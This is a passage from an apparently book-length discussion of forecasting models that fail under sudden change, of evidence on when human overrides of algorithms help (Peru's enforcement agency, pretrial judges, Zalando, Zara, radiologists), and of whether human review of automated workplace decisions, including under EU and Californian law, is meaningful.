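Now suppose the model gets the sales figure without the news. A chain of cafés might have started buying its toilet paper at the shop, in which case sales will stay near 300. The same figure supports two opposite forecasts, and better reasoning cannot show which is right. Even a very clever analyst at head office could not tell, but a cashier who had watched people fill their trolleys would know.

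The flood at the deputy's shop raises the same difficulty. A language model would attribute the poor sales to the six-week closure if someone told it about the closure. Without that information, even a more capable model may produce the same wrong ranking with a better-written explanation. A firm could easily mistake the missing information for a lack of intelligence and buy such a model, but it would gain more from giving managers a way to report closures.

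General models also don't help a firm that keeps relying on its old sales equation. Someone has to connect the equation to a system that can check its output, or notice the problem in another way.

### Noticing a change and declining to answer

The simplest protection is to check whether new inputs resemble the training data. If weekly sales used to average 100 packs with a standard deviation of 10, a week of 300 is 20 standard deviations above average, and software can flag it before anyone places an order. This check misses a change such as a discount chain opening next door, because sales of 100 still look normal. That kind of change shows up only in the model's errors, which the firm can't measure until it knows the outcomes. Instacart learned within hours or days whether an item had been on the shelf, but Zillow waited months to learn what a home would sell for and kept buying in the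 meantime.

A model can also be designed to make no prediction when a case looks unfamiliar. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model developed with data on 515,720 patients from two health systems. The model marks patients as "indeterminate" when their data look too different from what it has learned, which should reduce false alarms. Somebody still has to assess those patients, and in a crisis there may be many of them at once.

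### Retraining on new data

Models also go out of date gradually, and the usual fix is to retrain them. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. A model adapted to the newer patients with a specialised method missed about as many cases as one simply trained on data up to 2016.

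Retraining a model after a sudden event can make its predictions worse. Take two years of ordinary weeks in which sales averaged 100 packs with a standard deviation of 10, and add the single week in which sales of 300 were followed by sales of 40 the next week. The line that minimises squared error now has a slope of about −0.05 instead of 0.9. After a normal busy week of 110 packs, the old model would have predicted 109, but the new one predicts 99. One unusual week has removed almost all of what the model had learned from 104 normal ones, because squaring gives a very large error so much influence. The analysts would do better to leave that week out or treat panics as a separate kind of week, but they can only do this if they know that it was a panic.

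### Supplying the missing cases

Analysts sometimes give rare cases extra weight during training. This can help with events that occurred a few times, but not with events that never occurred, because there are no examples to weight.

Simulation can supply examples that are missing from the historical record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model produced a storm that struck the American east coast. The simulated storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower. They produced similar storms from four other hurricanes. Zhang and colleagues also want to add simulated extremes to training data, use methods from extreme-value statistics and combine AI with physics, according to their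 lead author's university, KIT (2026).

A simulated storm is useful only if the simulator is accurate for storms nobody has seen. In their 2025 cyclone paper, Sun and colleagues point out that generative AI has not yet been shown to produce physically realistic extremes beyond its training data, and they prefer simulations based on physics. The retailer has no equations of comparable quality for shoppers' behaviour.

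Better real data can also help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a global AI model trained on a cyclone database as well as general weather data. It predicted the strength of storms, a long-standing weakness of AI models, better than specialised models did.

### Modelling causes

A causal model represents what produces an outcome, so it can still work when familiar patterns no longer hold. Tambe and colleagues recommended causal reasoning for personnel decisions, where data are scarce.

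The retailer could model households instead of sales. Suppose a shop's customers use 100 packs a week, whatever they buy. When they buy 300, they put 200 aside. If they then meet 60 packs of each week's needs from their cupboards, they will buy

100 − 60 = 40 packs

a week for a little over three weeks, and after that sales will return to 100. A model of this kind needs no earlier panic in its data, because people went on using toilet paper at the same rate throughout. The same reasoning would have warned the bakery counter that some of Friday's extra customers would come from Thursday.

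The forecast depends on getting the causes right. Yoghurt does not keep, so shoppers who buy three times as much of it will not still have it a month later. People also use more of many things at home during a lockdown, so the figure of 100 would be too low. The firm can only guess how fast shoppers will use up their stocks until the first weeks' sales come in. It also still has to find out who bought the 300 packs, because the whole calculation is wrong if they went to the chain of cafés.

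## Do human overrides improve on the algorithm?

A shop manager who knows that a chain of cafés bought 300 packs can correct a forecast made without that knowledge. Firms let managers override algorithms because of cases like this. But managers also override when they mistakenly believe they know something useful, and the firm usually can't tell at the time which kind of override a manager is making.

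### The broken leg

Meehl, whose research favoured formulas over expert judgement, allowed an exception. Suppose a rule predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, and such predictions are right nine times out of ten. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the rule and predict that he will stay at home.

The rule's 90 percent is based on all the recorded evenings that resembled this one, and the man could walk on nearly all of them. The observer is certain that his leg is broken, and she needs no statistics to know how a broken leg affects a trip to the cinema. That fact outweighs everything else the rule takes into account. The rule could hardly include it, because broken legs are too rare in the records to estimate a weight for them.

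A cold, by contrast, might lower the man's chance of going from 90 percent to 80, so the best prediction is still that he goes. An observer who overrode the rule every time he had a cold would make the predictions worse despite her private information, because she would be wrong four times out of five.

Even a few colds mistaken for broken legs can cancel the benefit of the real ones. Say a regional manager reviews 1,000 predictions of whether a product will sell out. In 10 cases she knows something decisive, and the model is wrong in all 10. In the other 990 the model is right 80 percent of the time. If she overrides only the 10, she adds 10 correct predictions. Now suppose she also thinks she sees a broken leg in 99 of the ordinary cases. Reversing those predictions corrects about 20 errors and spoils about 79 predictions that were right, so the firm ends up with

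10 + 20 − 79 = −49,

or 49 fewer correct predictions than the model would have made alone. Each mistaken override costs 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 correct predictions on average, so she can afford 16 of them for her 10 good ones. If the model were right 95 percent of the time in ordinary cases, she could afford only 11.

People understandably often think they have found a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overriding the algorithm. Almost every deputy has something unusual about him, and a manager who knows him can easily name a fact that the ranking leaves out. She will find it much harder to see how little most such facts matter.

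### Matching cases to staff in Peru

Managers did better than an algorithm in an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) describe in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*. Analysts at the agency prepare legal cases against firms accused of breaking environmental rules. A case expires if the agency does not finish it within nine months of notifying the firm of the charges, or twelve with an extension. Team leaders had always decided who got which case. In 2023 the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a large backlog, and it wanted to share the work more evenly.

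Its new algorithm treated this as a knapsack problem, which involves fitting the most valuable set of items into a limited space. The items were cases, each with an expected number of working days, and the space was each analyst's time. The algorithm drew up a list of cases for each of the 95 analysts. For 39 of them, managers received the cases without the algorithm's assignments and shared out those 572 cases as they saw fit. The other 56 analysts received the algorithm's lists, with 833 cases in total.

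By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44.1 percent of the cases that managers assigned and 37.8 percent of those that the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for sector, case and analyst differences, the algorithm lowered the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. This estimate is fairly weak, because adjusting only for sector gave a drop of 4.3 points, which could easily be due to chance, and a test that repeatedly reshuffled analysts between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.07. There was no detectable difference in fines or appeals, so analysts don't seem to have finished more of the managers' cases by being careless.

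The loss came mostly from complex cases, where the algorithm lowered timely completion by about 9.5 points, compared with less than 1 point for simple cases. When managers assigned cases, experienced analysts' cases were 15 points more likely to be complex than those of similar but less experienced colleagues. Under the algorithm, this gap was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. However, the evidence on complex cases is no firmer than the main result, and another of the researchers' tests found no reliable difference between simple and complex cases.

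Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the managers' success to soft information, such as knowing who writes well and who copes with deadlines. Managers probably did know such things, but the pattern in the data concerns years of experience, which the agency had on file. The agency also ran the algorithm in June, before it had hired 34 of the analysts, so the algorithm could not have taken skill into account for about a third of the staff. An algorithm that ran later and gave complex cases to experienced analysts might have closed much of the gap.

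The managers assigned cases from scratch, without seeing what the algorithm had proposed for their analysts, so they were not overriding it. They also had fewer analysts than usual to think about, which may have let them take more care. The experiment shows that this algorithm left out something valuable, but a manager who could change a few of its assignments might have done better or worse than either group.

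One part of the experiment combined human and algorithmic decisions. The algorithm suggested completion dates, which the agency displayed for some cases but not others. Analysts finished cases on time about 4 percentage points more often when a date was displayed. The gain was about 5 points among analysts whose managers had assigned their cases and close to zero among the others, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Managers could still match cases to people, and the dates gave analysts a schedule that managers had not provided.

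### Judges who overrule the score

Many American judges see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial, and they can ignore it. It is difficult to count how often they are right to do so, because the court learns how a defendant behaves only if he is released. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out what he would have done. A simple count can therefore include only the overrides that released a defendant.

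In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods to get round this problem. They studied decisions made by judges in one American city from October 2016 onwards, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of them did worse than it would have, and most of that group chose no better than at random. The other 10 percent were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

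The researchers offer suggestive evidence that the successful judges were more likely than the others to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. This fits Meehl's example closely, because the better judges seem to have looked for facts about the person in front of them. By contrast, a judge who has just read about a terrible crime by a released defendant may see the same danger in the next defendant charged with a similar offence, although the crime is almost no evidence about him.

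The result describes only overrides, so a judge who usually follows the recommendation and overrides it badly in a few cases may still decide well overall. The result also doesn't show why the weaker judges overrode the algorithm. Some may have wanted to look skilled, as in Weitzner's model. Some may have cared about consequences that the researchers' measure of accuracy leaves out, although that would not explain why other judges were both fairer and more accurate.

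It is tempting to conclude that an organisation should find its best tenth and give only them the power to override. Few firms have enough decisions to do this. Suppose the retailer has 30 regional managers and each overrides five forecasts a year. If every override were no better than a coin toss, the chance of a manager being right at least four times out of five would be

(5 + 1) / 32 ≈ 19 percent,

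so five or six of the 30 would look gifted by luck alone.

### Blocking price cuts at Zalando

An online shop can test overrides directly by randomly allowing some and blocking others. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test at Zalando, a large European fashion retailer. Three of the four researchers worked for the company.

Zalando's software forecasts each product's weekly demand in each country at 15 discount levels. It then picks the discounts that should bring the highest profit while meeting the company's revenue target. Category managers, who might each handle only one range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can choose a deeper discount instead. They follow fashions closely and may notice that a style has gone out of favour before the sales data show it. Their overrides covered about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent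 of revenue.

They also have a handicap. A category manager sets one discount for a product in every country, whereas the software sets a separate one for each. Suppose a jacket costs the firm €50 to supply, and these are its sales at two prices:

| | Sold at €90 | Sold at €60 |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 | 12 |
| Country B | 2 | 12 |

The software charges €90 in A and €60 in B, for a profit of 400 + 120 = €520. A manager who notices that the jacket is hardly selling in B at €90 is right that it needs a discount there. But if she cuts the price to €60 everywhere, profit falls to 120 + 120 = €240, which is less than the €480 the firm would have made by leaving the price at €90 in both countries. Her override does harm because it also applies the discount in A, where the jacket doesn't need one.

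Zalando was cautious at first. It ranked the managers' proposed discounts by their predicted effect on profit margins, compared with the software's own price, and experimented only on the worse half, which covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days it blocked the managers' discounts on a random selection of these products and let the others through. The managers did not know about the experiment.

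The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. This time the company blocked every proposed discount in the treated group, good or bad. The table shows what blocking did to the products whose prices managers had wanted to cut:

| | Worse half of overrides (first experiment) | All overrides (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
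| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No reliable change |

The 237 percent looks more dramatic than it is because it compares the gain with what these products would otherwise have earned, which was evidently little, since one half of the group would have made a loss. But blocking the overrides clearly helped, and the managers did the most harm where the software had predicted it. In the first experiment, the gain from blocking was 58 percent smaller for the better-ranked half of the overrides.

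The second experiment explains why the average was near zero. Huelden and colleagues split all the overrides at the middle of the ranking and found that blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, as before, but this time that could have been due to chance. A firm looking only at the average would conclude that overrides make no difference, even though some were losing money and others were earning it.

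Huelden and colleagues think safety limits explain why the software can identify a good override in advance but not choose that price itself. To prevent expensive mistakes, Zalando restricts how far the software can move a price in one week and how deep a discount it can give. A category manager can go beyond those limits. If her judgement and the software's forecast both favour a deep cut, the cut is probably safe. If they are right, the manager contributes a second opinion as much as private information, and the company might get part of the benefit by loosening the limits where its forecasts are reliable.

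Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Blocking the overrides in the first experiment cut sales by 65 percent, which left much more stock in the warehouse. If Zalando later had to sell those clothes at half price, some of the gain would have disappeared. A category manager who expected this may have been considering a longer period than the experiment measured.

### Clearance sales at Zara

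A study of the clothing chain Zara by Felipe Caro and Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca suggests that managers failed to look ahead. It covers seven clearance sales in which software recommended price cuts and local managers made the decisions. *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary from IESE, the Spanish business school where Saez de Tejada works, reports that managers who followed the software in a pilot raised clearance revenue by almost 6 percent. After Zara introduced the software worldwide, managers began to ignore its recommendations, sometimes more than half of them. They cut prices when the software recommended no change, and made deeper cuts than it recommended.

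The managers were used to weekly reports on how much stock was left, and they wanted to clear it as soon as possible. The software aimed for the highest revenue by the end of the sale. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. At £40 all of them go in the first fortnight, for £4,000. If the shop instead asks £60 at first, it sells 50, and when it then drops the price to £40 it sells another 40. It has 10 coats left over but has taken

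50 × £60 + 40 × £40 = £4,600.

A manager who looks at the stock report after a fortnight sees 50 unsold coats and concludes that the software has failed.

Managers who departed from the recommendations more often earned less revenue. This comparison is weaker than Zalando's because deviations were not assigned at random. Managers of difficult shops may have had more reason to override and would have earned less anyway. But IESE reports that most managers were more likely to deviate when they had too many recommendations to check. Private information would not produce that pattern, because having less time to consider each product does not give a manager more knowledge about it.

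Zara later gave managers feedback on the revenue they had achieved and made that feedback easier to interpret. The managers who had overridden the software most then followed it more. Their earlier overrides seem to have come more from habit and from watching the wrong figure than from firm knowledge of their customers.

### Taking an average instead of making a correction

Even a manager with a genuine broken leg can use it badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to blend their own forecast with the algorithm's in fixed proportions:

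final forecast = w × algorithm's forecast + (1 − w) × own forecast.

The weight w stays the same whether or not the person knows anything that the algorithm doesn't. The researchers call this naive advice weighting.

Suppose a shop manager forecasts how many sandwiches she will sell, and her own guesses usually come out 20 too high. The algorithm is accurate in ordinary weeks. In the second week a street festival, which the algorithm knows nothing about, will add 40 sales. She gives both forecasts equal weight:

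| | Ordinary week | Festival week |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 120 | 160 |
| Average of the two | 110 | 130 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 140 |

She raises the algorithm's number by 10 in the ordinary week, although she has nothing to add, and by only 30 in the festival week, when she should have raised it by 40. No other fixed weight would solve the problem. If she gave the algorithm a third of the weight, she would be right about the festival but 13 too high in the ordinary week. If she copied the algorithm, she would be 40 too low for the festival. She would be right both times if she started from the algorithm's number and added only the effect of what she alone knew.

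In an online experiment, participants could see an algorithm's predictions while forecasting demand for 20 products. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which raised their prediction errors by between 20 and 61 percent.

This complicates the usual advice to trust algorithms more. A firm that persuades its managers to rely more on every forecast will reduce their errors in ordinary weeks but increase them during festivals, so it needs managers who adjust their trust in each forecast according to what they know.

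The researchers found that people could do this better with a little help. In a second experiment, they told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and prediction errors fell by 25 percent. A manager who knows that the forecast accounts for the weather but not for local events, for example, has reason to adjust it for a festival but not for rain. A third experiment reduced errors by 34 percent by steering people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to deviate from the algorithm.

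A list of the algorithm's inputs may be safer than the fuller explanations that worried Sunstein and Gaffe, because it shows people which facts the algorithm leaves out without encouraging them to dispute its calculations. But it doesn't show how much a missing fact matters, so it does little to stop a manager from treating a minor fact as a reason to override the algorithm.

### Counting the same evidence twice

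Radiologists reading a scan often have information about the patient that an AI system lacks, such as the patient's history. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions in some cases and this contextual information in others. The AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but the contextual information did.

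An abstract of the same research in *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, attributes the disappointing result to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they did not allow for the overlap between the two.

The second error is easy to make. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain disease, and a shadow on the scan multiplies the odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, or a probability of 31 percent. The AI then flags the same patient. If the radiologist treats the flag as separate evidence of equal strength, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16:9, or 64 percent. But if the AI flagged the patient because of the same shadow, the flag adds no new evidence, and the probability is still 31 percent.

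Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build a general model of this problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, whether AI assistance helps depends partly on how much information it adds to what the person already has. A very accurate AI may therefore be of little use to someone who reads the same evidence equally well, and a less accurate one may be valuable if it draws on different evidence.

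The same mistake could happen at the retailer. The regional manager notices that a shop's sales have been poor and begins to doubt the deputy who runs it. The ranking puts him near the bottom, which she takes as confirmation. Both judgements rest on the same sales figures, so if a flood caused the poor sales, both are wrong. Agreement between a person and an algorithm means little when they rely on the same information, and an override is most useful when the person's information is separate.

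When people give AI too little weight, distrust may be less of the reason than it appears. In another experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and to a lesser extent because they underrated the AI. Showing such people the algorithm's excellent record would leave most of the problem in place, because they would also need to see their own record.

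A person and an algorithm together still need not do worse than the better of the two. In an online experiment that simulated hiring, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) compared ways of giving recommendations, including giving none in some cases. They argue that firms can design recommendations so that person and algorithm complement each other. They think the design should start from how people respond to recommendations, since even very accurate recommendations may change a decision that the person was about to get right.

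### Do people do better when something new happens?

Human overrides seem most likely to help during a new event, because a person can see it happening and the algorithm has no record of it. There is little evidence on whether people do better in these cases, because most research on overrides covers routine decisions. Zalando's experiments lasted about two weeks each, which is too short to compare ordinary trade with a crisis, and the research at Zara covers clearance sales, which happen every season.

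The Peruvian agency comes closest. It had just taken on dozens of temporary staff whose experience varied widely, and managers handled this better than an algorithm that ran before many of those staff had arrived. But the agency had planned the change itself, managers had time to think, and the work was the same as before.

The failures of 2020 and 2021 are more dramatic, but nobody set them up to test whether overrides help. The Michigan nurses' reports about the sepsis alerts show that staff can recognise a problem, but not that they then found more patients with sepsis than the model would have. People at Zillow bought more homes when they could have bought fewer.

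The judges' results suggest that human overrides could either help or hurt in a crisis. The best judges used private information, which is needed when an event is new. The other judges were more likely to overreact to salient events, and a shock such as a pandemic is salient to everyone, so people who override badly in response to vivid events may do so even more in a crisis.

A person facing a new event also has to know which way the algorithm is wrong, and by how much. Anyone can tell both when the event is a broken leg, but they were harder to judge after the panic buying, when the retailer's model predicted sales of 280 packs and the shop sold 40. A manager who saw the empty shelves would have known that something unusual was happening, but she might well have ordered 600 packs to be safe. That would have left her with 560 unsold packs, compared with 240 if she had followed the model.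 To improve on the model, she had to realise that shoppers' cupboards were full. Even if she had correctly predicted sales of 40, averaging that with the model's 280 would have led her to order 160 packs and have 120 left over.

People who have lived through a similar event elsewhere may do better, but years of experience in ordinary weeks would not help in the same way. A manager who has worked in the trade for twenty years but never seen shoppers panic has no more relevant past cases to draw on than the model, although she can reason about what shoppers will do, or ask them.

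Firms could collect much better evidence than this from their own forecasts if they saved the algorithm's original figure each time someone changed it. They would have to compare the errors of the two figures for the same week. Suppose managers adjust forecasts only in unusual weeks and reduce the average error from 50 packs to 40, while the forecasts they leave alone in ordinary weeks are off by 5 packs. Anyone who compares adjusted forecasts with unadjusted ones will find errors eight times as large and blame the managers, even though they changed forecasts only in weeks when the model was failing.

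## Does human review make algorithmic decisions acceptable and accountable?

A firm might let managers change an algorithm's output even if it knew that their changes did no good on average, because managers may refuse to use a forecast they can't change. Employees may also want to know that somebody looked at their case and will answer for the result. There is fairly good evidence that managers are more willing to use an algorithm when they can change its output. The evidence that review gives employees someone who can answer for the decision is much weaker, because reviewers often lack the means to check what they approve.

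### A small amount of control

In the first experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people forecast American high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and knew that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could only use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 percent did.

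People were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a second experiment, conducted online with 816 people, 47 percent chose a model they couldn't change. That rose to 71 percent when they could adjust its forecasts by up to either 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68 percent when the limit was 2. Those with the 2-percentile limit changed the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average.

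Participants who could adjust the model also made better forecasts, because more of them used it. Suppose people miss by 23 percentiles on their own, the model misses by 17.5, and people who adjust the model miss by 18.5. If 47 percent use a fixed model, the average error is

0.47 × 17.5 + 0.53 × 23 ≈ 20.4.

If 70 percent use an adjustable model, the average error is 0.70 × 18.5 + 0.30 × 23 ≈ 19.9. The firm gains even though the adjustments increase the error. But if it could make everyone use the model unchanged, the error would be 17.5. The argument for giving people control to win them over therefore applies only where they are free to ignore the algorithm.

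A third experiment tested whether the effect lasts as people gain experience. After ten forecasts, participants who had been able to modify the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model better than themselves. They were also more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round, after learning how large the errors were. A supplementary study found that people also preferred another person's forecasts when they could modify them, so they wanted a say in the forecast whether a person or an algorithm produced it.

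*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same task with 292 people in Switzerland, more than half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich. Participants chose between estimates from a statistical model and estimates from another person. They knew the two were equally accurate on average, and the researchers had picked estimates that never differed by more than 2 percentiles. In one group, the chosen estimate became the participant's answer, while participants in the other group could change it first.

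Participants in the first group chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, and the option to change its estimates raised this by 7 percentage points. Being able to change the estimates also made answers slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. Using the algorithm more often couldn't make up for this, because the alternative was equally good. Participants who could make changes were still more confident in their answers (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

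Researchers have also tried methods other than giving people control. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23, in units similar to Cohen's d. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random person who received one of these treatments would, about 56 percent of the time, be more favourable to the algorithm than a random person who did not. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55, or about 65 percent. The most promising included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither improves the algorithm or gives anyone control over it, so a firm could use both to promote a bad algorithm.

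All of this concerns decision users. If the retailer lets its regional manager adjust the promotion list, only she gains control. Earlier evidence gives little reason to expect the deputies to feel better about it. The pooled studies found no reliable gain in acceptance from user participation, and people were still less willing to help colleagues when a manager used an algorithm to evaluate them. A deputy might still be reassured if he believed that the manager had weighed his case, but whether he was right would depend on how she reviewed the list.

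### Do reviewers check?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. A reviewer can follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the software did not flag it. The bias was mild in the Swiss experiment. Participants changed the algorithm's estimates as often as the other person's, but their changes to the algorithm's estimates were slightly smaller, averaging about 10.5 percentiles compared with 11.4.

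More worryingly, participants stepped in no more often when the model made a large error. They changed 60 percent of estimates that were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, compared with 64 percent of better estimates, and their changes to the worse estimates were smaller. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake". However, these monitors saw only the nine facts that the model had used, and they never learned the students' real scores. A student who did far better than her profile suggested looked to them like every other student with that profile. The experiment is good evidence against review by people who know no more than the software does, but weaker evidence about managers who have information the software lacks.

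When reviewers see the software's output also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they received it before forming their own view. A firm could therefore ask reviewers to record their own decision before seeing the software's, but in most reviews they see the software's output first because it prompts the review.

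Forming an independent view takes time. Suppose the regional manager has four hours to approve 40 names, or six minutes each. If she needs 20 minutes to read a deputy's record and phone his shop, the full list would take more than 13 hours. She can skim every case or study 12 of them, but her signature will appear beside all 40 either way.

Refusing can also mean more work for her than approving, because she may have to justify a refusal to head office and find another candidate, while she need not explain an approval. In some firms she can't refuse at all, just as the supervisor could not change the weekend rota. Training her to notice the algorithm's mistakes would be pointless in those firms.

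Reviewers can also change too much. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a psychology article, attributes bad corrections partly to people's need to contribute. That may be why the Swiss participants changed 63 percent of the estimates although they had nothing to add. The number of changes can't show whether review is working. A manager may change nothing because she has stopped reading or because the list is right, and she may change half of it because she knows her staff well or because she wants to feel useful.

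### Accuracy is the wrong test for some reviews

Suppose a firm's software accuses 1,000 workers of fraud and is right about 990 of them. A reviewer clears eight of the 10 innocent people, but also 20 of the guilty. Her review raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 to 22, but the firm dismisses two innocent people instead of 10.

The review is worth having if dismissing an innocent person is more than two and a half times as bad as keeping a guilty one, because the eight innocent people it saves then outweigh the 20 guilty people it keeps. Most people would set the ratio much higher, at least for small frauds. The Swiss experiment scored overestimates and underestimates equally, which suits forecasts but not accusations. A fall in average accuracy is therefore a weaker objection to reviewing dismissals than to reviewing demand forecasts.

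To prevent any mistaken dismissals, the reviewer still has to recognise some of the innocent people. If she approves all 1,000 cases without reading them, the firm pays for the review but dismisses the same ten workers as it would have without it.

### Legitimacy for the system and blame for the reviewer

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, went further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. He argued that people can't perform most of the functions that such policies give them, and that the policies therefore do harm. When people suspect a tool of bias or error, requiring a human to oversee it seems to answer the objection, so the agency goes ahead and uses it. The overseer then fails to catch the errors, and people suffer from a tool that the agency might otherwise have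 had to fix or give up.

The strength of this argument depends on what would have happened without the rule. If a retailer would have automated its dismissals anyway, even a poor review may save a few people's jobs. But if head office, a works council or a regulator accepts the software only because review is promised, the same poor review has made things worse. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine both the justification and the evidence.

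He wrote about governments, which answer to voters. A retailer has no comparable public process for approving its ranking, but its staff or their union could demand the same evidence.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person overseeing an automated system can absorb the blame when something goes wrong, protecting the system and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice in doing. Automation had helped create the conditions in which the pilots made errors, but many accounts of the crash focused on the errors themselves.

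The regional manager with 40 names is in a similar position. If a deputy proves that his score was wrong, the firm can point to her signature, although she didn't choose the criteria, couldn't see how the software weighted them, and had six minutes. Workday's defence that recruiters make the decisions could put recruiters in the same position.

Some blame of this kind is fair. If the manager had the deputy's file, an afternoon to read it and the power to strike out his score, but approved the list without looking, she deserves some of the blame. The practical way to prevent a moral crumple zone is to give reviewers the control that their responsibility implies, or to hold responsible the people who denied them that control.

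### Conditions for a real review

Sele and Chugunova don't reject human review. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, they write that the balance for or against it depends on the software's reliability, the reviewer's expertise and whether the reviewer can see and understand the software's inputs. Participants in their experiment received the inputs but had no expertise, feedback or other source of facts.

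A reviewer can improve on the software when she has, or can get, information the software lacks. Nurses at the University of Michigan were on the wards, so they recognised that sepsis alerts had become a problem. At the retailer, the easiest way to get such information is often to ask the person concerned. A deputy will mention a six-week closure straight away, and the manager can confirm it with one phone call. This helps the deputy only if the manager has time to ask and the answer can change the result.

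The firm then needs to record, for each case, the software's original output, the reviewer's decision, the evidence she consulted, her reasons and the result of any appeal. These records would show whether reviewers ever reverse the software, and whether the reversals later look right. The firm can also test reviewers by planting errors. If head office adds ten false scores to a year's lists and the manager approves nine of them, she isn't reviewing the lists in any useful sense. Catching eight would be better evidence that she is than any written policy could provide.

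None of this guarantees good decisions, since a manager with time and authority can still favour her friends, but it makes it possible to find out what the review achieves. Uber lost a dispute with its drivers largely because it could not show what its human review achieved.

### Four laws on human review

Several laws now require people to take part in algorithmic decisions about workers. Three of the best known are European, and the fourth is Californian. This was their position in December 2026:

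| Law | Decisions covered | What people must do | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Take a real part in the decision, or review it afterwards where an exception allows automation | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of high-risk AI, including in hiring, promotion, dismissal and performance evaluation | Monitor the system, with the ability to disregard, override or stop it | 2 December 2027 for workplace systems |
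| EU Platform Work Directive | Automated management of platform work, such as driving or delivery | Decide on suspensions and terminations, and review contested decisions | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the software's output if the employer primarily relies on it | 1 July 2027 |

Two of the four did not yet bind any employer, and Article 22 was the main rule in force for most European firms.

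Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, put forward their point of view and contest the decision.

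Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This gives firms a reason to keep a nominal reviewer, because if a person takes part in a decision, the firm does not need to qualify for one of the article's exceptions. Courts therefore have to decide how much that person must do for the article not to apply.

### Uber's driver deactivations

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers because it suspected them of fraud. Three received messages that did not specify what they had allegedly done wrong, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case. Uber told all four that the decision was final. Each lost access to the work and its income. They challenged the company in Amsterdam, where its European business is based.

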